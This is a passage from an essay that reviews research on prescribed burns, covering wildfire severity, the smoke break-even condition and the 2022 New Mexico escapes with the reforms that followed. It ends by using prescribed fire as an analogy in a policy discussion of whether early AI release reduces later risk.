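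Even 27% is much less than 62%. Part of the gap comes from the circles, since real burns have irregular edges and some treated ground must have ended up in the rings. For a smaller group of Californian treatments with mapped boundaries, the reduction was 36%, compared with 29% using circles drawn at the same places. The rings may also have burned less severely because fires that had weakened in the treated patches were still weak when they left. And a satellite index of damage need not fall in proportion to, say, the height of scorching on a trunk, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Both studies support the conclusion that prescribed fire reduces later wildfire damage and that mechanical treatment alone reduces it much less.

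The evidence that treatment helps is weakest near homes, where policy gives it priority. Kelp and colleagues found that treatments there lowered severity by 8.5%, which they could not distinguish from zero, compared with 20% elsewhere. Most of the treatments near homes used machines, but even those that used fire had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that crews burn very cautiously where smoke or an escaped fire could hurt people, and so remove less fuel.

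### Mild fires across all of California's forests

Both of those studies start from places that a wildfire reached. In *Low-intensity fires mitigate the risk of high-intensity wildfires in California’s forests*, Wu, Sverdrup and colleagues (2023) instead studied the state's forests as a whole, whether or not fire returned. They divided 124,186 square kilometres into one-kilometre squares and used satellite readings of the energy each fire gave off, which measure intensity rather than severity. They classed a square as burning at low intensity if the reading never exceeded 100 megawatts that year, and at high intensity if it exceeded 500.

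For each year from 2008 to 2020, the team estimated what would have happened to the squares that burned at low intensity if they had not burned. It compared them with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unburned squares whose earlier history matched that of the burned squares as closely as possible. The matching covered at least eight years and up to 1,383 measurements of past fire, weather, terrain and vegetation. If the two groups developed alike until the low-intensity fire, any difference afterwards is probably due to that fire.

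In conifer forest, mild fire mainly made later fires less intense and only slightly reduced how much burned. A square that had burned mildly was 64% less likely to burn at high intensity in the following year (confidence interval 41% to 78%), but only 16% less likely to burn at all. The ratio of these two risks suggests that, among squares that did burn again, the share that burned at high intensity was roughly 57% lower. In hardwood forest, the risk of high-intensity fire fell by about half, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

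Most of these mild fires were wildfires. Managers had set only 9.5% of the recorded forest fires, too few to analyse alone, so Wu and colleagues assume that mild wildfires and prescribed burns affect a forest in much the same way. Earlier research supports that assumption. A more serious problem is that the study selects fires by their outcome. It excludes squares that burned at moderate or high intensity from that year's comparison, so the 64% is the benefit of a fire that stayed mild and does not account for prescribed burns that became more intense. Some factor the satellites missed might also keep both the first fire and the next one mild. The team calculated how strong such a factor would have to be to account for the result, and judged its main findings reasonably robust.

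### How long the protection lasts

Treatments become less effective as fuel grows back. Davis and colleagues found that, across all types of treatment and forest, treatments reduced wildfire severity by an average of 66% when the wildfire came within ten years and 28% when it came later. Only thinning combined with burning still had a statistically clear effect after ten years. The 28% figure is probably too high, because a quarter of the comparisons in the older group mixed old treatments with more recent ones.

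The protection may not decline steadily. Davis and colleagues detected no loss of effect during the first decade in studies that gave exact treatment ages, nearly all of which were under ten years. Wu and colleagues followed squares of land for up to nine years and are confident that protection lasts at least six. The effect seems to last only about two to six years in Australian and Mediterranean vegetation, which is consistent with the roughly six years of lower risk that both sides accepted in the dispute over south-western Australia.

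A programme of burning therefore protects only as much land as it can keep treating. Wu and colleagues apply this to California's plan to treat 2,000 square kilometres of state and private land a year. If each treatment lasts five or six years, about 10,000 square kilometres would be protected at any time, or 8% of the state's forest. Where that 8% lies matters a great deal, because well-placed treatments may also help the land around them. Davis and colleagues cite two Californian studies in which treating 10–40% of a landscape reduced the proportion of severe fire across the whole area, but they regard the evidence on this as thin.

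### Most burns never meet a wildfire

Encounter probability is the chance that a wildfire reaches a treated area while the treatment still works. Beidler, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Encountering Prescribed Fire*, measured it for the national forests of the lower 48 states. They overlaid maps of 68,684 prescribed burns from 2003–2022, covering 7.75 million hectares, on maps of later wildfires. Wildfire reached 3.7% of the treated area within five years, 7.7% within ten and 14.4% within fifteen.

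Over the whole period, wildfires later reached 15.4% of the burns but covered only 6.2% of the treated area. The first figure is higher because a wildfire that touches only the corner of a burn still counts as an encounter. Encounter rates also varied widely by region. Two western forests, the Coronado and the Mendocino, had fifteen-year rates above 80%, while wildfires never reached most burns in the Northeast and Midwest. Much American burning takes place in the Southeast, far from the largest wildfires.

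As time passes after treatment, the chance that a wildfire will have reached the treated area rises, but so does the amount of vegetation that has grown back. The fifteen-year figure is nearly four times the five-year figure, but much of the increase comes after the period in which Davis and colleagues found the strongest protection.

### The break-even condition

Mark Kreider, who led the simulations of fire suppression, has since worked out when a prescribed burn prevents more smoke than it produces. *Prescribed fire is unlikely to reduce net PM2.5 emissions in most locations* (Kreider, Urbanski and Fargione, 2026) measures smoke as fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs even at low concentrations. Fargione also co-wrote the Davis review. The two papers are compatible because the review covers how a wildfire behaves on treated ground, while this paper covers how much smoke the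 whole landscape gives off.

Take a landscape of area A over a period such as ten years. An untreated hectare gives off y kilograms of particles if a wildfire burns it, and a prescribed burn gives off x kilograms per hectare. Managers burn a share Q of the land. The result then depends on four other quantities:

- T is the burn's own emissions relative to those of a wildfire on the same untreated ground, or x ÷ y.
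- p is the encounter probability, which the researchers treat as equal to the chance that wildfire burns any given point during the period.
- R is the proportion by which treatment cuts a wildfire's emissions where treated land burns.
- L is leverage, the wildfire area prevented for each unit of treated area that a wildfire reaches.

If nobody burns anything on purpose, the expected smoke is the area, times the chance of wildfire, times the smoke per hectare:

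A × p × y

With prescribed burning there are three terms, for the burns themselves, for wildfire on treated land, and for wildfire on the rest:

(Q × A × x) + (Q × A × p × y × (1 − R − L)) + ((1 − Q) × A × p × y)

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves the change that burning makes:

Q × A × (x − p × y × (R + L))

Burning lowers total smoke only if the last bracket is negative. Dividing that bracket by y turns x into T and gives the condition:

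T < p × (R + L)

The harm on the left side is certain because every burn produces smoke, while the benefit on the right side occurs only if there is a wildfire. The share of land treated, Q, is no longer in the condition, so burning more land can't turn a loss into a gain by itself. Doubling the amount of burning doubles both the treated area that wildfire will reach and the treated area that it won't. However, L might rise once crews have treated enough of a landscape for the patches to work together. The same reasoning applies to any policy that accepts a small, certain harm now to reduce a larger, uncertain one, including early AI release.

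The table sets the global estimates that Kreider and colleagues assembled beside the values that Kelp and colleagues used for two Californian wildfires.

| | Global median | Middle half of the estimates | Kelp and colleagues, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, the burn's relative emissions | 0.48 | 0.40–0.76 | 0.17 |
| p, encounter probability | 0.07 in 10 years | 0.03–0.18 | 0.75 in 8 years |
| R, reduction on treated land | 0.56 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.34 |
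| L, leverage | 0.27 | 0–1.04 | not counted |

In the median case, a prescribed burn releases 48 kilograms of particles straight away on a hectare where a wildfire would release 100. If a wildfire comes later, the burn prevents 56 kilograms on the hectare itself and another 27 by keeping the fire off about a quarter of a hectare elsewhere, for a total of 83. But the chance of a wildfire is only 7%, so the expected reduction is 0.07 × 83, or 5.8 kilograms. That is about 0.12 kilograms avoided for each kilogram the burn releases.

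To break even, p would have to be 0.48 ÷ 0.83, or about 58%. The paper uses unrounded inputs, so its figures differ slightly from these, with 0.115 in place of 0.12. The paper also reports that burning at the median values raises total emissions by 634%, a figure that applies to treating the entire landscape. Treating a tenth of it would raise emissions by a tenth as much, about 63%.

An untreated hectare with a 7% chance of burning has an expected wildfire emission of 7 kilograms. A treatment that emits 48 kilograms of smoke would therefore add more than it prevented, even if it eliminated all 7, unless it also kept wildfire off a lot of other land.

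### How firm is the result?

The encounter probability is the best measured of the four quantities. Its global figure is based on the chance of wildfire at the sites of 204,517 recorded burns in 16 countries. There is much less evidence for the other three. The median for R draws on a handful of studies and one earlier meta-analysis. Leverage is even harder to measure because nobody can observe the wildfire that a treatment prevented. One modelling study of 14 large American wildfires estimated it at 0.28 for the median fire, and a global comparison found no leverage at half of its sites.

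Still, the estimates would have to be off by a factor of about eight, all in the favourable direction, to reverse the median result. With p at 0.07, R + L has to be more than 14 times T, and at the median values it is 1.7 times T.

Managers could look for places where all four quantities are favourable. With T, R and L each at its most favourable 5%, burning would cut total smoke wherever the ten-year encounter probability exceeded 6.2%. But improving one quantity can worsen another. A burn that removes more fuel gives better protection later but produces more smoke now. A hotter climate brings more wildfire to the treated land, but may also make treatments less effective. Strong firefighting can raise leverage, because crews can use a treated patch to stop the flames, but it also reduces the wildfire that would make the patch useful. Thinning before burning may be the best way around the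 first conflict, because crews remove some of the fuel without burning it.

One simulation of California over 100 years found higher total emissions with prescribed fire than without it, even though repeated burning should make a forest more open, so that each burn gives off less smoke and does more good. A landscape can be both healthier and smokier with frequent mild fire. Kreider and colleagues cite an estimate that before 1800, when frequent fires kept many of the state's forests open, those fires may have released about 1.28 million tonnes of fine particles a year. The average for 2000–2023 was 206,000 tonnes, and even 2020 produced less than the pre-1800 estimate.

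### Why earlier studies found a saving

Kreider and colleagues reanalyzed 11 studies of prescribed burning, replacing unrealistic assumptions with measured values, and found that burning increased emissions of carbon or particles at 72 of 73 locations. The locations were in the Americas, Australia, Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, and the team used studies from which it could extract all four quantities. Many researchers had concluded that burning reduces smoke, and these studies had originally reported lower emissions at 72 of the 73 locations. The reanalysis changed the median result from a 46% decrease to a 210% increase.

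The usual mistake was to assume that every treated area would encounter a wildfire, which is easy to do when research starts from a famous disaster. *The Trade-offs between Wildfires and Prescribed Fires* (Li, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the smoke from the 2016 wildfires at Gatlinburg, Tennessee, with and without earlier burning. That is a sensible way to ask whether burns would have helped Gatlinburg, but using it as a guide to policy assumes an encounter probability of 1. The study looked at a place already known to have burned, while managers have to choose before they know where a wildfire will go.

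Other assumptions also made burning look more effective. According to Kreider and colleagues, *California Case Study of Wildfires and Prescribed Burns* assumed that burning eliminated all later wildfire emissions from the treated land. Another study assumed that each hectare of burning prevented 4.9 hectares of wildfire, a figure that came from misreading an earlier paper. That paper reported 1.37 hectares of wildfire prevented and 0.28 hectares promoted per hectare treated, since some treatments help fire to spread. Dividing 1.37 by 0.28 gives 4.9, but leverage, the net area of wildfire prevented per hectare treated, is the difference between them, about 1.1. That figure also covered only the most successful fires.

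The smoke results of Kelp and colleagues are the most instructive because they account for burns that never meet a wildfire. They estimated that 122 earlier treatments emitted 144 tons of particles and avoided 630 tons in the Creek and Slater fires of 2020. Assuming that 75% of treated land burns within eight years, they calculated a net smoke reduction of 14%. The values in the table pass the test, since 0.75 × 0.34 is about 0.26, well above 0.17.

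Beidler and colleagues found a ten-year encounter rate of 7.7% for the national forests. At that probability, the right side falls to 0.03 and the same burns fail badly. Kelp and colleagues counted a treated area as reached if a later wildfire appeared within five kilometres of it. They say their 75% agrees well with Beidler's rates for northern California. The Mendocino forest exceeded 80%, but over fifteen years. Kreider and colleagues report that no national forest had a ten-year rate above 43%.

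Burning in northern California may still be worthwhile, even judged on smoke alone. The values of T and R from the Creek and Slater fires were unusual, with clean burns and modest reductions. They require an encounter probability of 50% if leverage is zero, but only 28% at the median leverage of 0.27, which the most fire-prone forests could meet. The larger projections are more doubtful. Kelp and colleagues estimate that treating a million acres in California would add 288,000 tons of smoke and avoid 943,000 over the next five years. Since avoided smoke is proportional to the number of encounters, treatment would add more smoke than it avoids if fewer than about a third of the assumed encounters happen.

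Only one site, a dry eucalyptus forest in south-eastern Australia, kept its reduction after the corrections. The encounter probability there was about 50%. Studies of savannas in Brazil and northern Australia have also found reductions after allowing for burns that no wildfire reached. Fires are frequent in these savannas, and treated patches stop them effectively. If climate change doubled the encounter probability everywhere, which is an extreme assumption, 66 of the 73 sites would still have more smoke.

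### What average smoke leaves out

Kreider and colleagues write that their work "is not a critique of prescribed fire", which they call "unequivocally vital" for many ecological and cultural purposes. Burning can improve habitat and help trees survive drought, insects and disease, whether or not a wildfire follows. Their condition doesn't include burned homes or the loss of old trees. It also leaves out the carbon a forest fails to absorb in the decades after a severe fire, so it can't show whether burning helps the climate.

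The harm done by a kilogram of smoke also varies. Managers can choose a day when the wind will carry smoke away from towns, and can warn people to stay indoors. Wildfire smoke rises higher, where it more often reaches large cities, and it can be more toxic when houses burn. But many prescribed burns take place close to where people live. At the median values, smoke from a burn would have to be 8.7 times less harmful per kilogram than wildfire smoke for the burn to do no net damage to health. Across the 73 sites, the figure is 16. Kreider and colleagues think differences that large are conceivable, but they know of no measurements to compare them with.

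A second adjustment allows for the possibility that one large dose of smoke is worse than many small doses with the same total. Suppose a town has a 7% chance, over ten years, of a wildfire that would give it 100 units of smoke all at once. Managers can burn the area first, in ten parts on ten separate days, at 4.8 units a day. A wildfire would then produce 44 units. This example leaves out leverage to keep the arithmetic simple.

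If harm is proportional to smoke, the expected harm is 7 without the burns and 51 with them, so burning is about seven times worse. If harm instead grows with the square of the dose, a day with ten times the smoke does a hundred times the damage. Without burning, the expected harm is then 7% of 10,000, or 700. With burning, it is 366, of which 230 comes from the ten small doses and 136 from the possible wildfire. Burning now cuts the expected harm almost in half, though only the assumption about how smoke causes harm has changed. Whether smoke harms people in this way is an open question, which Kreider and colleagues raise but don't answer.

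Whether burning is worthwhile also depends on damage other than smoke. In the earlier example of a single hectare, burning added about 42 kilograms more smoke than it prevented, so it would have to prevent other losses that people consider equally bad. Suppose it reduces those losses by 62%, the same as the reduction in severity in the Davis review, though nobody has shown that losses of houses and lives follow severity so closely. With a 7% chance of wildfire, the benefits of burning then justify its smoke if the wildfire's other damage would be at least ten times as bad as the wildfire's smoke. The other damage may not be that bad on a remote hillside, but it easily could be at the edge of a town. However, Kelp and colleagues found no clear effect of burning on severity at the edges of towns.

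People who insure their houses make a similar choice: on average they pay more than they get back, but they accept this to avoid ruin. Prescribed burning is reasonable on the same grounds, as long as managers describe it as protection against disaster and don't also promise less smoke. But a burn that escapes can also be a disaster, and anyone who gives extra weight to rare catastrophes has to count escaped burns among them.

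## Why do controlled burns escape, and what rules are meant to stop them?

Prescribed burns seldom escape, and most escapes burn little extra land. But in the spring of 2022, two burns in the same New Mexico ranger district escaped and merged into a wildfire of more than 340,000 acres (about 138,000 hectares). That is nearly four times the area burned by all the Forest Service's declared escapes in the previous ten years. Both burns had written plans, so the escapes cast doubt on the agency's rules as well as its crews.

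### From burn plan to patrol

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), preparing a burn can take years. Staff first identify the need for it in a long-term plan for the whole forest, then study its likely environmental effects. After that, a burn boss, who will run the fire, writes a burn plan for the site.

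The burn plan has 21 parts. One is a rating of the burn's complexity as low, moderate or high, based on what could go wrong and how hard it would be to prevent. The rating determines how experienced the staff must be and affects most of the other parts, so a burn boss who underrates a burn will probably also plan for too few people. For the prescription, the burn boss describes the fuel on the site, models how it would burn in different weather and sets limits, such as relative humidity between 12% and 60% in one of the New Mexico burns. Above the upper limit, the fuel may be too damp to burn well enough to be worth lighting. The burn boss also plans how crews will light the fire and hold it inside its boundary, and names contingency crews to call if it escapes.

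A second burn boss checks the plan, and a forest manager, often the district ranger, approves it. The manager authorises the lighting separately, closer to the burn. On the day, the burn boss gets a new forecast, confirms that people and equipment are in place, briefs everyone and signs a go/no-go checklist. The crew then lights a small test fire in a place typical of the site. If it behaves as expected, they light the rest, while other firefighters watch for spot fires, which start where embers land outside the line. Afterwards crews put out smouldering material near the edge and patrol the site. If the fire escapes, the manager declares it a wildfire, which makes more crews and money available and obliges the agency to review what happened.

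### How often burns escape

The U.S. Forest Service (2022) reported in its national review of the programme that it lights about 4,500 burns a year and that 99.84% go according to plan, which leaves about seven escapes a year. GAO found 43 escapes among almost 50,000 burns from 2012 to 2021, or just over four a year.

The gap most likely arises because GAO counted only burns that officials had declared wildfires, while the agency's review also refers to undeclared escapes. The agency may also have averaged over a longer period. The U.S. Forest Service's *Southern Region Rx Review* counts 78 declared escapes in that region from 1990 to 2011, but GAO lists only five there in the following decade. Neither document establishes the reason for the gap. The agency's own figure also varies. Randy Moore, then its chief, spoke of "about six escapes per year" in remarks that Wildfire Today reported.

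A declaration is also an imperfect measure of danger. GAO describes one case in which officials declared a wildfire while the burn was still inside its boundary, because its smoke worried a nearby community and they needed aircraft to put it out. In other cases, according to the U.S. Forest Service, staff delayed the declaration because they feared the consequences for themselves, and help came later as a result. The 99.84% figure also appears to include burns that nearly escaped.

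Half of the 43 escapes burned 68 acres or less outside their planned boundaries, and only six damaged buildings. All 43 together burned about 89,600 acres outside those boundaries, with three-quarters of that in the five largest. No escape in the decade before 2022 was larger than about 21,000 acres.

### Hermit's Peak

The first of the two New Mexico burns, Las Dispensas, was part of a project to protect Gallinas Creek, which supplies drinking water to about 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico. In 2000 a severe wildfire, mostly in the next valley, sent ash and sediment into the city's water works, and the Forest Service began planning to thin and burn the forest upstream. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022), the work was then delayed by a government shutdown, the pandemic and a court injunction protecting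 the Mexican spotted owl. A burn boss wrote the burn plan in 2019, and the manager approved it in 2020 and again in October 2021. In March 2022 the district cancelled burns because of strong wind and damp fuel, and the manager signed an authorisation covering all of April.

On the morning of 6 April, forecasters expected humidity at the site to fall to between 9% and 13%. The prescription's minimum was 12%, so the crew knew before lighting anything that the air might become too dry. They planned to stop if it did.

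The crew lit the test fire at 11:34 a.m. on a knob with light, patchy fuel, where it would be easy to put out. An hour later the burn boss called it a success, and the crew moved downhill into much heavier fuel. The previous year, workers preparing the fire line had dragged cut branches at least 66 feet (20 metres) into the site. This cleared the line but left concentrations of dead wood further in, some of it under trees with low branches.

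The first spot fire appeared at 1:35 p.m. About 50 minutes later, burning trees threw embers over the line and started a larger one, which crews held to a quarter of an acre. The officer directing the lighting on that side repeatedly radioed the colleague in charge of containing the fire but got no answer. Wildfire Today's *Report released for the prescribed fire that led to the Hermits Peak* (2022) explains that the colleague's team was using a different channel.

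After a pause, the crew resumed lighting at about 3:45 for one more pass but stopped ten minutes later because of multiple spot fires. At 4:06, with about a dozen spot fires burning, the burn boss asked for the contingency crews, who were at a training exercise in Taos, about 70 miles (110 km) away. By 4:30 the fire was running uphill through the treetops, and a few minutes later the manager declared it a wildfire.

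By then humidity had dropped to 6%, although the lookout's handheld instrument showed 10%. At 1 p.m. the instrument had shown 22%, but the temperatures the lookout recorded implied 11%, already below the limit. The plan required the crew to take readings every half hour once humidity came close to 12%, but they continued to take them hourly.

Some of the most serious mistakes were in the plan. Its author had modelled the forest floor as needles and fallen wood. But thinning in 2008 had let in light and encouraged grass, which spreads fire faster, and the branches near the line were more like logging debris. The plan also assumed that crews would need to build about 1,500 feet (460 metres) of fire line an hour to contain an escape. The planners left out a calculation that would have given more than twice that rate, even on the most optimistic assumptions.

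Moore wrote in the foreword to the review that the employees "followed all procedures and policies". The review contradicts this, since it shows that they did not meet the plan's requirements for a representative test fire and half-hourly readings. But the reviewers also rated every applicable part of the plan as consistent with policy, including several they thought had contributed to the escape. For example, policy required a contingency plan, and the one in place provided too few crews. New Mexico's governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, found it hard to understand how officials could repeatedly re-approve an old plan without allowing for drought (Office of the Governor of New Mexico, *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn*, 2022).

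### Calf Canyon

The second burn looked much less dangerous. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022) records that crews burned piles of cut wood over several days in January, with varying amounts of snow on the ground. They finished on 29 January, but some piles smouldered for more than two months, at times under snow.

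On 9 April, three days after Las Dispensas escaped, crews responded to smoke from the piles. They built a line around 1.5 acres and watched it for a couple of days. The fire broke out again on 19 April. On 22 April winds gusting to 67 miles an hour (108 km/h) drove both fires 11 miles to the north-west, and they merged.

The Santa Fe National Forest said the second fire had "reignited". Wildfire Today (2022) objected that nobody had fully put it out. Aircraft mapping the Hermit's Peak fire had detected heat at the piles on 8, 10 and 11 April. They detected none between 13 and 18 April, but it is unclear whether every flight covered the site.

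A pile fire had already escaped in the same project area, although Moore said that one lasting through months of snow and frost was "nearly unheard of until recently". In the autumn of 2017, crews lit piles and expected snow to limit the fire. Little snow settled, the fire crept outwards for about three months, and officials declared it a wildfire in January 2018. It burned 350 acres outside its boundary. A team that studied it found weaknesses in communication and preparation, and both contributed to the Las Dispensas escape four years later.

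Smouldering piles also caused a third New Mexico wildfire in 2022, the Cerro Pelado fire. It covered more than 60 square miles and came within a few miles of Los Alamos and its national security laboratory. The Forest Service acknowledged the following year that its own burn was the cause, according to Associated Press' *US Forest Service burn started wildfire that nearly reached Los Alamos* (2023).

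The merged Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon fire destroyed at least 160 homes and hundreds of other buildings. Averaged over all the burns in that decade, the 43 earlier escapes covered less than two acres per burn. Including the 2022 fire raises the average to about eight acres. An average burn treats nearly 300 acres, so by area alone the programme still looks safe. But the damage depends on where the fire goes, and ten years of mostly small escapes gave little warning of this destruction. An AI developer with a long record of harmless releases could be misled in the same way.

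### Why the rules fail

Escapes rarely have a single cause. In one that GAO describes, staff working in a drought measured fuel moisture inaccurately and planned for too few types of vegetation. They then changed the order of lighting so they could use aircraft to burn a larger area. The change worried some staff, but they felt pressure to go ahead. When the fire spread, the agency found it had no agreement to use one of the contingency resources in the plan. Others that should have come within an hour arrived the next day.

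The U.S. Forest Service found similar problems in reviews going back 20 years or more. Crews had lit test fires in unrepresentative places, overlooked long-term drought and underestimated how complex the burns were. They had also burned near the dry, hot or windy end of the prescription and reached the limit sooner than they expected. The safeguards can fail together because they depend on the same information. If the burn boss misjudges the fuel, the complexity rating will be too low, the prescription too permissive and the contingency crews too few. A second burn boss working from the same description may not notice the mistake.

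Staff also feel pressure to burn. The agency sets targets in acres, and a crew that misses a suitable day may have to wait until the next season or lose the funding. But managers have strong reasons not to burn, and the U.S. Forest Service's *Barriers to Prescribed Fire Implementation, Possible Solutions* lists smoke, personal liability and politics among them. These pressures need not balance out, because a district can put off a burn for years and then hurry to complete it on a day with marginal conditions, which is roughly what happened at Las Dispensas.

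### The pause and the new rules

On 20 May 2022 Moore stopped all prescribed burning on national forests. He had planned a 90-day pause, but it lasted nearly four months, according to Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires* (2022). The national review required seven changes before burning could resume, including five to how the agency prepares and authorises burns.

| Subject | Earlier practice | New rule |
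|---|---|---|
| Burn plans | Plans could be years old | Staff check every plan against current fuel and drought, and a manager certifies it again |
| Briefing before authorisation | The manager and either the burn boss or fire staff | Also includes whoever would send contingency and wildfire crews |
| Length of authorisation | Sometimes up to a year | One day at a time |
| Final checks | The burn boss set the contingency crews' response time | 30 minutes at most for moderate- and high-complexity burns; the burn boss also assesses fatigue, experience and pressure |
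| Manager's presence | No such national rule | On the forest for all high-complexity burns and 30–40% of moderate ones |

The other two changes required supervisors to explain the review's findings to everyone involved in burning, and the chief to appoint someone to oversee the reforms.

At least two of the new rules could have stopped the Las Dispensas burn. Crews in Taos could not have arrived within the required 30 minutes, and a manager deciding that day would have seen the forecast of 9–13% humidity. The rules do less to stop fires escaping from smouldering piles. Managers must now confirm a workable plan to patrol the burn until the fire is out, but somebody still has to find the heat under the snow, and crews usually burn piles when most seasonal staff are away.

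The rules also make safe burns harder to carry out. Officials in all four forests that GAO examined said they had too few qualified managers to authorise burns daily or attend them. One region that burns a great deal received permission to try response times of 60 or 90 minutes for low-risk projects. Another was preparing a proposal in early 2024 to relax daily authorisation for pile burns. That change might be sensible for most piles, but pile burns accounted for 16 of the 43 escapes in GAO's list, and the Calf Canyon fire also started from one.

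### Who paid, and what remained undone

Congress, rather than the ranger district, paid for the compensation. Under the Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon Fire Assistance Act of September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency handled claims and paid victims from a special fund. Congress provided $2.5 billion at first and another $1.45 billion that December. Spread over the 50,000 burns of the preceding decade, this comes to about $79,000 per burn. A district doesn't have to set aside that sum when deciding whether to light a fire, so its budget understates the risk.

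The Forest Service had made all seven changes by January 2023, but much of the longer reform was unfinished when GAO reported in June 2024. The new procedures were still interim guidance, and the agency had no timetable for more than 40 further improvements suggested in its review. It had also moved the job of coordinating the reforms into a post with other duties and decided not to reconvene the advisory team.

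GAO recommended that the Forest Service plan its workforce, write a timetable for the reforms and decide how many people it needed to manage them. It also recommended measuring reduced wildfire risk instead of only counting acres. Acreage targets encourage staff to choose land that is cheap and easy to burn over places where a burn would do more good, and can add to the pressure to burn in poor conditions. In mid-2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, though this may be partly because the agency hadn't provided new information. As the Forest Service carries out more burns, the number of escapes will rise unless the escape rate falls.

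### Fewer safe days to burn

A warmer climate will make it harder for crews to wait for better conditions. *Climate change is narrowing and shifting prescribed fire windows* (Swain, Abatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) counted the days each year when conditions in the western United States met weather and fuel-moisture limits taken from real burn plans. Using 18 climate models and a moderate-emissions scenario, it projected that the annual number would fall by 17%, or about ten days, between 1981 and 2060.

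The number of suitable days falls most when vegetation is already drying out, by 25% in spring and 31% in summer, but rises by 4% in winter. In the Four Corners region, which includes New Mexico, the annual decline is 29%, or about 16 days. The northern part of the West loses only 1% over the year and gains 58% in winter.

The decline so far has been less uniform. Between 1981 and 2020, some cool, wet areas gained suitable days, probably because vegetation that had been too damp to burn well dried out. Further drying could bring vegetation in those areas below the minimum moisture for a prescribed burn. Swain and colleagues also note that agencies already leave many suitable days unused, so weather has not been the main obstacle.

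The agency says its main obstacle is a shortage of trained staff. A burn boss takes about eight years to qualify, and the firefighters who carry out burns are often away fighting wildfires when conditions are right. Burning more in winter would use some of the remaining suitable days, but many seasonal staff are off work then, and crews in the Southwest can no longer count on snow to put out fires left smouldering.

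## Does early AI release use up the danger, as a burn uses up fuel?

A prescribed burn makes a forest safer because the fire itself destroys fuel. Releasing an AI system reveals where people are vulnerable, but the danger falls only if somebody then fixes those weaknesses. For example, a hospital that learns of a flaw in its software still has to install the patch.

The comparison can still hold where people make the repairs and AI development doesn't undo them. Fuel also grows back after a burn, but it takes years and usually returns to about its old level. A weakness that AI exploits may come back within months and be worse, because the next model is stronger.

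### What a release could use up

Software flaws fit the analogy best. Once someone fixes a particular flaw in a program, it is gone, like a fallen branch that has burned. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that internet worms, programs that spread by copying themselves across networks, did billions of dollars of damage. For a while, 15-year-olds could knock large shopping sites and search engines offline. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at patching. Software that finds flaws automatically has outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download it. It still became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

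But the supply of findable flaws also grows, because programmers write new code and stronger models find flaws in old code that weaker ones missed. Drought can similarly add fuel without new growth, by drying green vegetation enough to burn.

An organisation can keep repairing flaws and still fall behind. In an invented example, it has 200 findable flaws left over from last year, another 200 turn up, and its staff fix half of the total, so the backlog stays at 200. If a better model turns up 800 new flaws every year and the staff still fix half of the total, the backlog climbs towards 800. To hold it at 200, they would have to fix 80% of the total each year. The schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan name as under-defended are the least likely to manage that.

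A gap in the rules is also partly like fuel, because a regulator who has filled it doesn't have to fill it again next year. In an earlier essay arguing that AI is a "normal" technology, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010. American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Circuit breakers have lasted because they respond to the fall in prices, whatever program caused it. But a rule written around a feature of current AI systems becomes outdated once new systems lack that feature.

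*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence stops an attempt from doing its initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. Its examples of remedies include backup power for hospitals and rerunning an election after proven manipulation. Neither depends much on how clever the attack was, so remedies should go out of date more slowly than measures aimed at what a particular model can do.

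People can also prepare without a release to prompt them. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI tools that find flaws. If people can prepare from a forecast, early release should get credit only for the extra preparation it prompts.

Users who trust AI too easily can learn caution by using it, but until recently most of them had little practice. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Use has grown a lot since then, but a count of users still overstates exposure because it includes people who use AI only a little. Similarly, a count of prescribed burns that met a wildfire overstates the contact between them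 if it includes burns the wildfire touched only at a corner.

What users learn can also mislead them later. Someone who learnt to spot fake photographs by looking for extra fingers may feel confident about a newer fake with normal hands. Early release can also reduce trust, which is worth keeping, unlike the dead needles that a burn removes. If a release teaches people to doubt everything, they become less likely to believe fakes but more likely to reject real evidence. Bernardi and colleagues describe a "liar's dividend", in which a public figure can dismiss real evidence as fake because people believe they can't tell AI fakes from genuine recordings.

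Capability overhang is harder to assess, because people use the term for different gaps. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses it for the gap between what leading laboratories have built and what they could quickly build if they chose to and were allowed to. The case for early release usually concerns the gap between what laboratories have built and what they have released. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) uses the term for the gap between people who make full use of released systems and everyone else. It reports that a typical power user uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced "thinking capabilities" as a typical user does.

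Releasing a model gives the public abilities that only the laboratory had, but on the day of release it also widens the gap between what people could use and what they do use. That gap can last a long time. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) argues that models already on sale are capable enough to transform large parts of the economy, while people's systems and processes are slow to keep up. Unused abilities could also come into use suddenly, for example if somebody built a cheap product that made them easy to reach. Frequent releases therefore don't guarantee that the public will experience AI's effects gradually, and each new model widens the gap again.

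### The overhang argument, premise by premise

Fear of an overhang is still one of the main reasons for releasing early. The argument needs five premises:

1. Developers will keep building stronger systems whether or not they release the current ones.
2. Whatever they withhold will reach the public eventually, through a later release, a leak or a rival.
3. It will then arrive as a jump.
4. A jump does more harm than the same rise in small steps.
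5. Early release doesn't speed up development so much that the lost time outweighs the smoother path.

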